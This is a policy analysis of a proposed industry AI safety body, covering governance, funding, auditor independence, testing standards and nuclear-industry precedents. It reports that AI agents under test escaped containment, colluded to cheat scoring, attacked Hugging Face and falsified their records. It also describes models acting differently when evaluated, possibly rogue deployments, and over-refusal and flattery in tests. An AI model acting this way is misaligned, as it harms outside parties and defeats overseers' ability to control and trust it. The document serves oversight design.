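Hassabis's essay mentions independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board but doesn't give their share of the seats. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described an independent majority that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Government members would bring knowledge of classified threats and make it easier to turn the rules into law later, but they would also bring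 politics onto the board. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setters and auditors over a regulator that the White House controls.

The founding document needs to define "independent." Christiano sits on the board of the foundation connected with OpenAI. Barnes runs METR, which might want SAFA's approval as an auditor. Either might give excellent advice, and people with their knowledge and no ties to the industry would be hard to find. But a body that approves auditors shouldn't take advice on the criteria from the head of an auditor unless that person stays out of the decision. Who appoints the independent members and who can decline to reappoint them matter just as much. If the companies do both, a director who wants a second term has a reason to avoid opposing them.

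A board's voting threshold can prevent an independent majority from passing rules on its own. On a board of nine with five independent members, the five can pass a new rule by simple majority even if the other four oppose it. If the rule needs two-thirds, the five need a sixth vote, and the other four can block it by voting together.

Equal votes among the companies would stop the largest from dictating terms. But two founders could then pass a rule that hurts the third, or many small members could outvote the companies whose models carry most of the risk. Weighting votes by revenue or computing power would solve that problem by giving the leading companies control, which is what outsiders fear. A workable compromise is to give each company one vote on general rules and require some independent support for every rule. The companies would have no vote on individual cases, because a developer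 has an obvious interest in whether a competitor's model may go on sale.

### Who decides what counts as "frontier"

Both Hassabis and the SAFA working group would leave this definition to the body. In Hassabis's version, a model qualifies when it reaches certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body updates regularly. The rule covers models from any country, whether open (anyone can download and run them) or closed. Models that score lower, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.

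Benchmarks measure capability more directly than training computation does, but "updating" them can mean two things. The body could raise the threshold as the best models improve, so that the rules always cover only the few leading developers. A model that needed a full review in 2026 might then need none in 2028, though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Or the body could keep the threshold fixed, and the rules would reach more and smaller developers every year as capable models become cheaper to build. A fixed threshold is better for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a moving one is better for general duties, such as publishing technical details.

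Founders who set the threshold for frontier status can abuse it by setting it low, which imposes costs on smaller competitors, or high, which keeps the label exclusive. Hassabis told Axios that frontier status would be a "prestige kind of asset". If customers come to see it as a mark of quality, an exempt developer would save the cost of a review but lose sales. Australia's planned law would not let developers set the threshold.

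### The charge that the leaders are forming a cartel

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, who co-founded and runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In the remarks quoted by The Straits Times, he objected to who writes the rules, who may take part and whose interests they protect, rather than to rules as such. That is consistent with Cohere's later decision, in November, to join OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call, which promises common technical standards.

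The reported plan gives him some support. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face SAFA's first round of evaluations, though they could come under its standards later if their models reach the threshold. This spares them money and trouble at first, but their competitors will have written the rules by the time they apply to them. Open-model developers have particular reason to worry, because they cannot recall or repair copies that other people have downloaded. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would look neutral but would in effect ban open release. That might be the right rule for some models, but companies that sell closed models should not be the ones to decide it.

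Leaving open models out of the first round also fits poorly with Hassabis's warning to Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber capabilities, and worse. But he added that the major developers' future closed models would be dangerous too, so starting with the most capable systems is defensible. A second round that still left out open models would be harder to defend.

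Hassabis wrote the founders' fullest answers to the charge two months before Gomez made it. In his plan, any organisation can become a frontier developer by building a model that reaches the benchmarks, small developers are exempt, and open-source representatives sit on the board. The first two provisions address access to the label and cost, but the rules would still be in place before a newcomer joined. Only the board seats address the complaint about who writes the rules, and it is not known whether SAFA will keep those seats.

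Several founding rules would go further:

- Developers approaching the threshold get a vote on the rules before the rules apply to them.
- The independent board members alone set the threshold, and they publish their reasons.
- The body publishes each draft rule, takes comments from anyone and answers the serious ones before it votes.
- Admission follows written criteria, and an applicant that the body turns down can appeal to an outside arbitrator.
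- A rule that open-model developers cannot meet needs a published finding that no less restrictive rule would control the danger.

These would slow the body down, which is a problem when models change every few months. An emergency rule could take effect at once and lapse after 90 days unless the board approved it through the full procedure.

With such rules in place, Gomez would have much less to object to, and Cohere might reasonably join. A fairer vote or a better appeals procedure would not persuade Meta, because Zuckerberg objects to industry-wide coordination itself. Meta would need some other reason to join, such as a large customer or a government that buys only from members.

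## Funding the body and paying its auditors

The terms of admission have to include a fee. Hassabis wrote in July that his proposed body should have substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, because it would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power to test models at scale. SAFA's founders have announced no budget, and without the federal supervisor that Hassabis proposed, the companies may end up both paying for the body and deciding how much it gets.

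### What existing bodies cost

FINRA is by far the most expensive precedent. The *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts its operating expenses at $1.224 billion, about 10% below the 2025 budget. After a voluntary buyout, FINRA has budgeted for 3,812 staff, down from 4,382. It receives no taxpayer money, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Roughly two thirds of its revenue comes from regulatory fees. The three main fees are based on a firm's revenue, its trading and its number of registered staff, which also determine how much work the firm creates for FINRA.

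FINRA publishes the formula for its revenue fee. In 2026 a firm pays a flat $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue and between 0.0549% and 0.3909% of revenue above that, depending on the bracket, according to FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*. The firm also pays $225 to $245 for each registered representative and a small fraction of a cent for each share traded.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators of American nuclear plants set up in 1979, costs less than a tenth as much. It had revenue of $104.9 million and 383 employees in 2021, according to *Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a profile by the data aggregator Intellispect. INPO's dues depend on how many plant sites and reactors a member has, which is easy to check because a member cannot conceal a reactor. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes this formula and adds that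 the board, which then consisted entirely of utility executives, approves the dues every year.

Newcomers are harder to convince that the money is well spent. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several reactor start-ups are hesitating to join INPO. A former official of the nuclear regulator told him that such companies question any cost that does not directly help their profits. INPO replies that safer plants are also cheaper to run, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI safety body would struggle to give start-ups a comparable figure.

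Organisations that work on AI safety have had far less money. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic donors. The congressional statement accompanying the 2024 spending law allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. This is the clearest figure for CAISI, though it is old. A budget of that size would help explain the SAFA working group's doubts about CAISI.

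A budget of $200 million a year would therefore be large for AI safety but modest for a regulator. INPO and FINRA spend or take in roughly $270,000 to $320,000 per employee, and at that rate $200 million would support 600 to 750 people. The actual number would be much smaller, because AI researchers are expensive and some of the budget would go to computing power.

### Sharing the bill

Suppose, as an illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic share a $200 million budget in proportion to revenue. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual run rate, meaning its current revenue projected over a full year, was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Both figures come from unnamed sources. If they are right, each company would pay about 0.15% of its revenue. The choice of formula hardly matters to either of them, but it matters a great deal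 to a third member with revenue of $0.5 billion:

| | Equal split | Proportional levy | FINRA's 2026 revenue fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ($70 billion) | $66.7 million (0.10%) | $103.3 million (0.15%) | $72.7 million (0.10%) |
| Anthropic ($65 billion) | $66.7 million (0.10%) | $95.9 million (0.15%) | $66.3 million (0.10%) |
| Third member ($0.5 billion) | $66.7 million (13%) | $0.7 million (0.15%) | $0.4 million (0.08%) |
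| Total | $200 million | $200 million | $139 million |

Equal dues are simple to collect and give each founder the same financial leverage over the body. But no company of the third member's size would pay 13% of its revenue to join, so equal dues would exclude small developers even if the admission rules allowed them in. The proportional levy avoids this problem because it charges the small member less than $1 million. However, OpenAI would pay more than half the budget, and the staff would know that the body depended on its membership.

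Revenue-based dues are harder to set for Google because most of its revenue comes from advertising. A levy on total revenue would charge it for business that has little to do with frontier models, while a levy on AI revenue would lead to disputes over how much of a search advertisement's price is due to AI. If dues depend on members' sales, a decision to hold back a profitable model also reduces the body's income the following year, though reserves can cover some of the loss.

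Dues could depend on computing power instead. A start-up that trains a very capable model before it has many customers would then pay for the work it creates for the body. But developers guard their computing figures, and the body would have to verify them before billing anyone. The formula would also need to count the computing power used to run models, not just to train them.

### Money from other sources

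With per-test fees, the developers that use the service most pay the most. FINRA raises about a quarter of its revenue from similar user fees, and from 2027 it may charge up to $1.125 million to review a single public offering. An AI developer, however, could save money by submitting fewer versions of a model. A tester that depended on such fees would also have a reason to avoid upsetting developers, because it would want their repeat business. An annual charge for an agreed amount of testing, owed in full whatever the results, would weaken both incentives.

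Fines are a poor source of regular income, since a body that needs them to pay salaries has a reason to find violations. FINRA budgets as if it will collect none. Its board or finance committee must separately approve any use of the money, which is limited to purposes such as new technology and investor education, and fines do not affect staff pay. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines that year, about 5% of its operating revenue. A body with three members would need an even stricter rule, because one large fine could be a substantial part of its annual budget. It could give the money from fines to outside safety research.

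Government grants would reduce the companies' influence over the body but expose it to politics, and a new administration or a hostile legislature could end the grants within a year. A grant covering perhaps a quarter of the budget might be most useful, because it would be large enough to keep inspections going if a member stopped paying and small enough for the body to survive losing it. SAFA has no federal backing, so it can hardly count on federal money.

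An endowment gives the most independence, since donors cannot take back what they have given. At a payout of 5% a year, a $200 million annual budget would need an endowment of $4 billion, or about 3% of one year's revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The companies could afford it, but they may not want to give up their influence over the budget, and a body with a guaranteed income can become complacent. A reserve is a cheaper substitute. FINRA's reserve came originally from the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and its board wants it to cover at least one year of spending. With a reserve that size, a safety body could lose its largest payer and still finish an investigation.

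### Why a paid auditor tends to be lenient

SAFA may leave much of the inspecting to outside auditors. How those auditors are paid would then matter as much as SAFA's own budget.

A company that hires an auditor usually wants a clean report, and it knows more than its customers do about how thorough the audit was. If the auditor is strict, the company can hire a more lenient one the next year, and other auditors will notice that the strict one lost the contract. Standards can then fall without bribery, as auditors give clients the benefit of the doubt on a few close questions one year and a few more the next.

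The usual counterargument, that an auditor known for leniency will lose business because nobody will believe its reports, holds when mistakes come to light quickly. But a missed flaw in a frontier model may stay hidden for years, or show up only in an accident that people can blame on something else.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of an alternative comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting plants there had to submit an environmental audit every year, and they chose and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, and the other 240 carried on as before.

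Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff later repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

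The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot separate the effects of the random assignment, the payment system and the repeat visits.

### What carries over to AI

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own external auditor, as the plants in Gujarat used to do, so the same conflict of interest arises. AI auditors may have higher professional standards, but Gujarat's results are a reason not to rely on that.

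SAFA could adopt much of this remedy. Its planned system for qualifying auditors would give it a list to choose from. Developers would pay into a common fund, SAFA would assign and pay the auditors, and a second team would repeat a randomly chosen share of the work. A developer could object to an auditor that also works for a competitor, but could not simply ask for a different one.

Repeating an audit is harder for AI. A technician can go back to a chimney and measure the soot again, but two competent teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A disagreement would not prove that either team had been lenient. The second team could still rerun the original tests on the same saved version of the model and check whether the first report left out bad results, but it would have more trouble judging whether the first team had chosen the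 right tests.

Another difficulty is that there are only a few frontier developers, and few organisations have the skill and security to examine them. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to spread among them. Choosing an auditor at random from three candidates gives less protection than choosing from thirty, especially if all three hope to work for the same developers on other projects. Frequent rotation would also be wasteful, because an embedded evaluator may need months to learn how a company's systems work. Assignments of two or three years that the company cannot renew would be a reasonable compromise.

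The fall in pollution is the part of the result least likely to carry over. Gujarat's regulator had legal power over the plants, so an honest report could lead to a penalty, whereas one to SAFA might lead only to an uncomfortable discussion at a board meeting. The central pool would also be less independent if the companies under audit controlled it. An auditor would not have to please any one developer, but could still lose work by displeasing all of them, for instance by arguing that the industry's safeguards were inadequate.

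### Protecting the body from its payers

Four rules would limit the influence that companies gain by paying for the body.

- **Funding for several years at a time.** FINRA's schedule fixes most of its fees through 2029, and the SEC approved the changes. A safety body without a supervisor could write the multi-year funding that Nguyen and colleagues recommend into its membership contract. Members would sign for three to five years and pay each year's dues in advance, and a company that resigned would still owe the rest.
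- **A limit on any one member's share.** A cap of 25% would mean that no single departure could cripple the body. But a cap that low needs at least four large payers, and SAFA has three founders. Until more companies join, it would need grants or a reserve to fill the gap.
- **Cooling-off periods for staff.** In 2007 about a third of INPO's technical staff were on loan from the industry, typically for 18 to 24 months. Such people bring current knowledge, but they also expect to go back. An AI safety body could borrow staff too, provided that they did not inspect their own employer, and could make its inspectors wait a year before joining a company they had examined. It would probably have to pay them for that year, since developers can offer much higher salaries. Inspectors should also sell any shares they hold in the companies they examine.
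- **Computing power pledged in advance.** Testing can stall if a developer finds that it has no chips to spare in the week before a release. Members should promise a fixed amount for each quarter, and the body should decide how to use it. It should also avoid testing a model on computers that belong to the model's developer or to a direct competitor. That will be awkward for a body that counts Google among its founders, because Google is also one of the largest suppliers of cloud computing. Cash to rent capacity elsewhere would be safer than free use of a member's machines.

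## Writing testable rules and checking compliance

An inspector with a secure budget still needs rules specific enough to tell whether a company has broken them. The promise "We will test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release" is too vague. A developer could keep it by running an old test for an afternoon on the day before launch, with the model's safety filters switched on.

### From a promise to a standard

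To turn the promise into a standard, the body has to settle the details that the promise leaves to the company. A draft might run as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. Models. The standard applies to any new or modified model that clearly outperforms the last one the developer tested, as measured by a short screening test. Testers examine it with the most tools and computing time that any customer or employee will get.
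2. Tests. The body supplies the tasks, keeps some of them secret and confirms that each one has a solution. They range from finding a single software flaw to breaking into a simulated company network.
3. Effort. Testers get a version of the model without safety filters or training to refuse, three weeks of access, and enough computing power for 60 attempts at each task.
4. Threshold. The model counts as dangerous if it succeeds even once at a task from the hardest group, or if the testers cannot rule out that it could.
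5. Containment. Testing starts only after a separate team has tried and failed to break out of the test environment.
6. Evidence. The developer keeps the tested version of the model, its settings and complete records of every attempt for two years, and the body may inspect them.
7. Deadline. The body receives the report 20 working days before release, and before employees use the model widely. Further training that raises the screening score restarts the clock.
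8. Signatures. The head of testing and the chief executive sign that the report is complete. The outside tester signs separately and can attach an objection.

A model that counts as dangerous stays unreleased until its safeguards hold up against the same testers.

The first clause relies on a screening test because developers can get around a limit on training computation. Besides running a smaller model for longer, they can fine-tune a model, reuse parts of existing models or expand a model, according to research by Pistillo and Villalobos that Ansari cites. The test measures the result, whichever method the developer used.

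The test uses 60 attempts because that many will usually reveal whether a model can do a task one time in twenty. If the attempts are independent, a single attempt would miss this ability 95% of the time and ten would miss it 60% of the time, but 60 would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). An ability that shows up this rarely is still dangerous because attackers can also keep trying. The drawback of using more attempts is more false alarms, since a model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts would cross the threshold about 45% of the time.

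Rules should require that every test task have a solution. Many tasks in ExploitGym, the cyber test that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, have none. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way. If a company set its danger threshold at 75% of such tasks, no model could reach it without cheating.

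### Procedure or outcome

Most of these clauses regulate procedure, so an inspector can use records to check compliance, such as whether the developer gave the testers three weeks. But a company can follow a procedure and still cause harm. OpenAI was testing its models for cyber capability, as the original promise requires, when its agents escaped and attacked another company. OpenAI had switched off the cyber filters for the test. Doing so measures a model's capability more accurately but makes the test more dangerous, which is why the draft needs a containment clause.

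An outcome rule would forbid the harm itself, such as a model under test reaching an outside system. OpenAI clearly failed to meet that standard in July. Outcome rules also leave developers free to improve their methods. However, an inspector may learn of a breach only after the damage is done. Years without an accident also prove little about the risk of a rare disaster, so the body has to regulate procedure as well.

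Some outcome rules can be checked earlier. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will examine at OpenAI the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, among others. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and an evaluator can look for one before anyone gets hurt.

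### Ways of checking

A company's own report is the easiest check because outsiders need no access, but it omits whatever the company did not look for or preferred not to mention. A reviewer can catch some of these omissions, but the work is slow. For example, on 5 November METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. A safety body that wanted such a review finished before a release would have to start it much earlier.

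Tests before release require access to the model, preferably without its filters. In 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers several versions of GPT-5, including one without training to refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Such tests provide little evidence of how a model behaves inside the company. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and within three weeks copies of that model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluation may still have been sound, because METR's evaluations measure what a model can do on its own, whereas the attack arose among hundreds of agents working together on OpenAI's systems.

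An external audit covers the company as well as the model, so the auditor also needs internal documents. The closest example is a pilot that METR began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company provided its most capable internal models, their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded, as summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. The pilot assessed risk at one point in time, not compliance with a rule. Still, Meta took part even though it rejects common safety standards, which suggests that some companies will accept shared inspections before shared rules.

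Rivals can also test one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of one set of factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and got more wrong.

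Competitors have the skill to find each other's mistakes, and each of these two reported unfavorable results about its own models. But neither saw the other's training records or unreleased systems, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Each had also designed its tests around the weaknesses of its own models, which makes the scores hard to compare. A shared body could make scores comparable by writing one set of tests and having every member run them on every other member's models.

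Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal problems that inspectors did not know to ask about. They require a confidential channel and protection from dismissal rather than access to computers, and they still miss anything that nobody notices or dares to report. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation, but a safety body could check the number if it had a clear definition of an incident and a register of reports.

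Protecting staff who raise concerns is harder. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) to protect them from retaliation if they act in good faith. Yet after the disputed firings in the autumn, Mikita Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). When AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, compared the developers' policies, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. A membership contract could give every employee the right to speak to the body privately. It could also require a company that dismisses someone soon afterwards to prove to an arbitrator that it had another reason.

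### Progress on embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and can ask for records as questions arise. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like" access. Anthropic reported on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

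Accenture is the odd choice among the evaluators. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet the standard proposed in an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

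OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, each with different terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers (six people, four months) | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
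| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks from early December) | May not publish results about models that stay inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This gives outsiders more access than they had before, but less than OpenAI promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements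 over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it falls short of the September pledge.

The rules on publication matter as much as the rules on access. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove material because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce gives its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A shared body should also be able to publish such a list, so that readers can see what was refused even when the evidence stays secret.

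Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw if the period has a fixed end. A shared body could set that period in one contract for all its members, so that no evaluator has to negotiate alone with a company whose goodwill it needs.

### What the Hugging Face investigation could establish

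The July break-in tested how much outsiders can learn after a serious incident. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately during a test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many cooperated to cheat the automatic scoring, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI agreed the terms of an outside investigation with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July, and all three published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. That was quick for such a complicated event, but no outside rule set the publication date.

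The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They read or searched about 1,300 agent records, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in computing credits but did not pay for the assessment.

Only one visit was planned at first. OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and eventually supplied 1,196 records from a broader search, including some from the first set. Wijk and colleagues write that the extra visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but a less cooperative company could have stopped after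 two days.

The investigation was limited in both scope and access. OpenAI set the dates under review, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The seven agreed questions did not cover the quality of its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from reproducing the behaviour or finding out what else the model might have done.

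The evidence was also imperfect. At least 7% of the agent records contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small experiments in falsification. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats this reliance on AI as a sign of an incomplete study. The investigators admit the weakness but say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

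OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Investigators who depend on companies' invitations can hardly avoid worrying about discouraging future ones, and these investigators disclose that this worry affected their judgment calls in editing.

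A standing body with a right of entry would depend less on invitations. METR had already described what a full investigation needs, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and recreate similar situations, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. A membership contract could add several duties:

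- The company notifies the body within 24 hours and preserves all records.
- It keeps a copy of the model that investigators can run in a secure environment.
- The investigators choose the questions and the period, and can extend both.
- They publish a first account within 30 days, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes over what to remove.

In July, those terms would have allowed investigators to examine the training that produced the behaviour. Other developers need that information most, because their own models may have learned the same behaviour.

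### The limits of a test tied to release

Some models can tell that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In July the agents reasoned at length in writing about what the scorer would check, including a check that OpenAI had not built. Under a release rule, a bad test result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. The body should compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use inside the company, and a large difference should delay the release.

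Tests also become too easy as models improve. Once a model solves nearly every task, its score shows only the minimum it can do. OpenAI faced this sort of uncertainty in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. A standard can deal with this by making each set of tests expire, perhaps after six months or as soon as any model solves 80% of the tasks. Until a replacement exists, the draft's fourth clause would treat the model as dangerous. Weak tests would then delay developers, giving them a good reason to help write better ones.

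Serious harm can occur before a model is released, which is the hardest problem for a release rule. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule tied only to release would never have applied to that model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings as on the model.

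A standard therefore needs earlier triggers. It could require a developer to report to the body before first giving a model access to internal systems, at fixed points during a long training run, and every three months while employees use the model. Full testing each time would slow research considerably, so the early reports could consist of the screening score, a containment check and a list of incidents. The body would also need evaluators on site, since companies don't publicly announce when they start using a model internally.

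## Enforcing without legal power: nuclear operators and chemical makers

A company may ignore a serious problem that an evaluator reports. A safety body without legal power has to rely on embarrassment, money or somebody else's authority to get a response. Two American industries have tried this. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and many people credit it with making reactors safer. Chemical makers started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. Most researchers who studied the programme found no sign that it reduced its members' pollution.

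### How INPO grades a plant

INPO evaluates each plant at regular intervals and returns sooner if it has concerns. In 2021 about 20 evaluators spent two weeks at Nine Mile Point in New York State, according to IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union with members there. They observed work in every department. At an exit meeting they listed five strengths and two areas for improvement, and the final report was due about a month later. INPO grades plants from 1 (the best) to 4, and Nine Mile Point had a 2 and hoped for a 1.

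Field notes from Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, show how the evaluators worked in 1985. Each sheet starts with an objective, for example that managers should monitor daily work to improve it. The evaluator records what he saw and adds a finding and a recommendation. Some evaluators worked at other plants, so they knew the usual excuses. Problems a plant had failed to fix appeared again in the next report.

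Top executives attend the exit meeting. INPO does not publish its grades, but it shows them to the chief executives of the other member companies at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant got a bad grade then faces peers who know that an accident there could also shut down their own plants.

A bad grade can also affect a plant's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its customers, insures reactor owners against damage to their plants and the cost of buying power during a long shutdown. By 1984, NEIL required Philadelphia Electric, which ran Peach Bottom, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report as a condition of insurance. A contributor to NukeWorker (2012), a forum for people in the industry, lists a lower insurance rate among the rewards of a good grade, but the remark is anonymous and gives no figure, so it is poor evidence of how much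 a grade is worth. The reporting condition is better documented, and it gave INPO's findings to an insurer that would have to pay for an accident.

### Peach Bottom

INPO nearly failed the best-documented test of these pressures. The details are known because Austin (1988), then president of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded a private INPO letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

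In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining. They told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5, then the lowest grade. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low". The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that he sent them a special letter. In April he met the two top executives privately after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. Operators at other plants had already made similar mistakes, but Peach Bottom's operators had received no training based on them.

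The regulator, the NRC, was reaching the same conclusions. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by operators it considered generally complacent. In November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive to express concern. By then INPO had completed another evaluation and raised the grade slightly, to 4.

That improvement was misleading, because operators were sleeping on night shifts at about the same time. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They told management what they saw, and when that did not help, they told the NRC. Neither INPO nor the NRC had discovered the sleeping by inspecting the plant.

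On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down. One reactor was already off for refuelling and the other had to stop within 36 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, which adds that operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months. People interviewed for the Philadelphia Electric Company's internal investigation described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. The NRC blamed managers as well as operators. It explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

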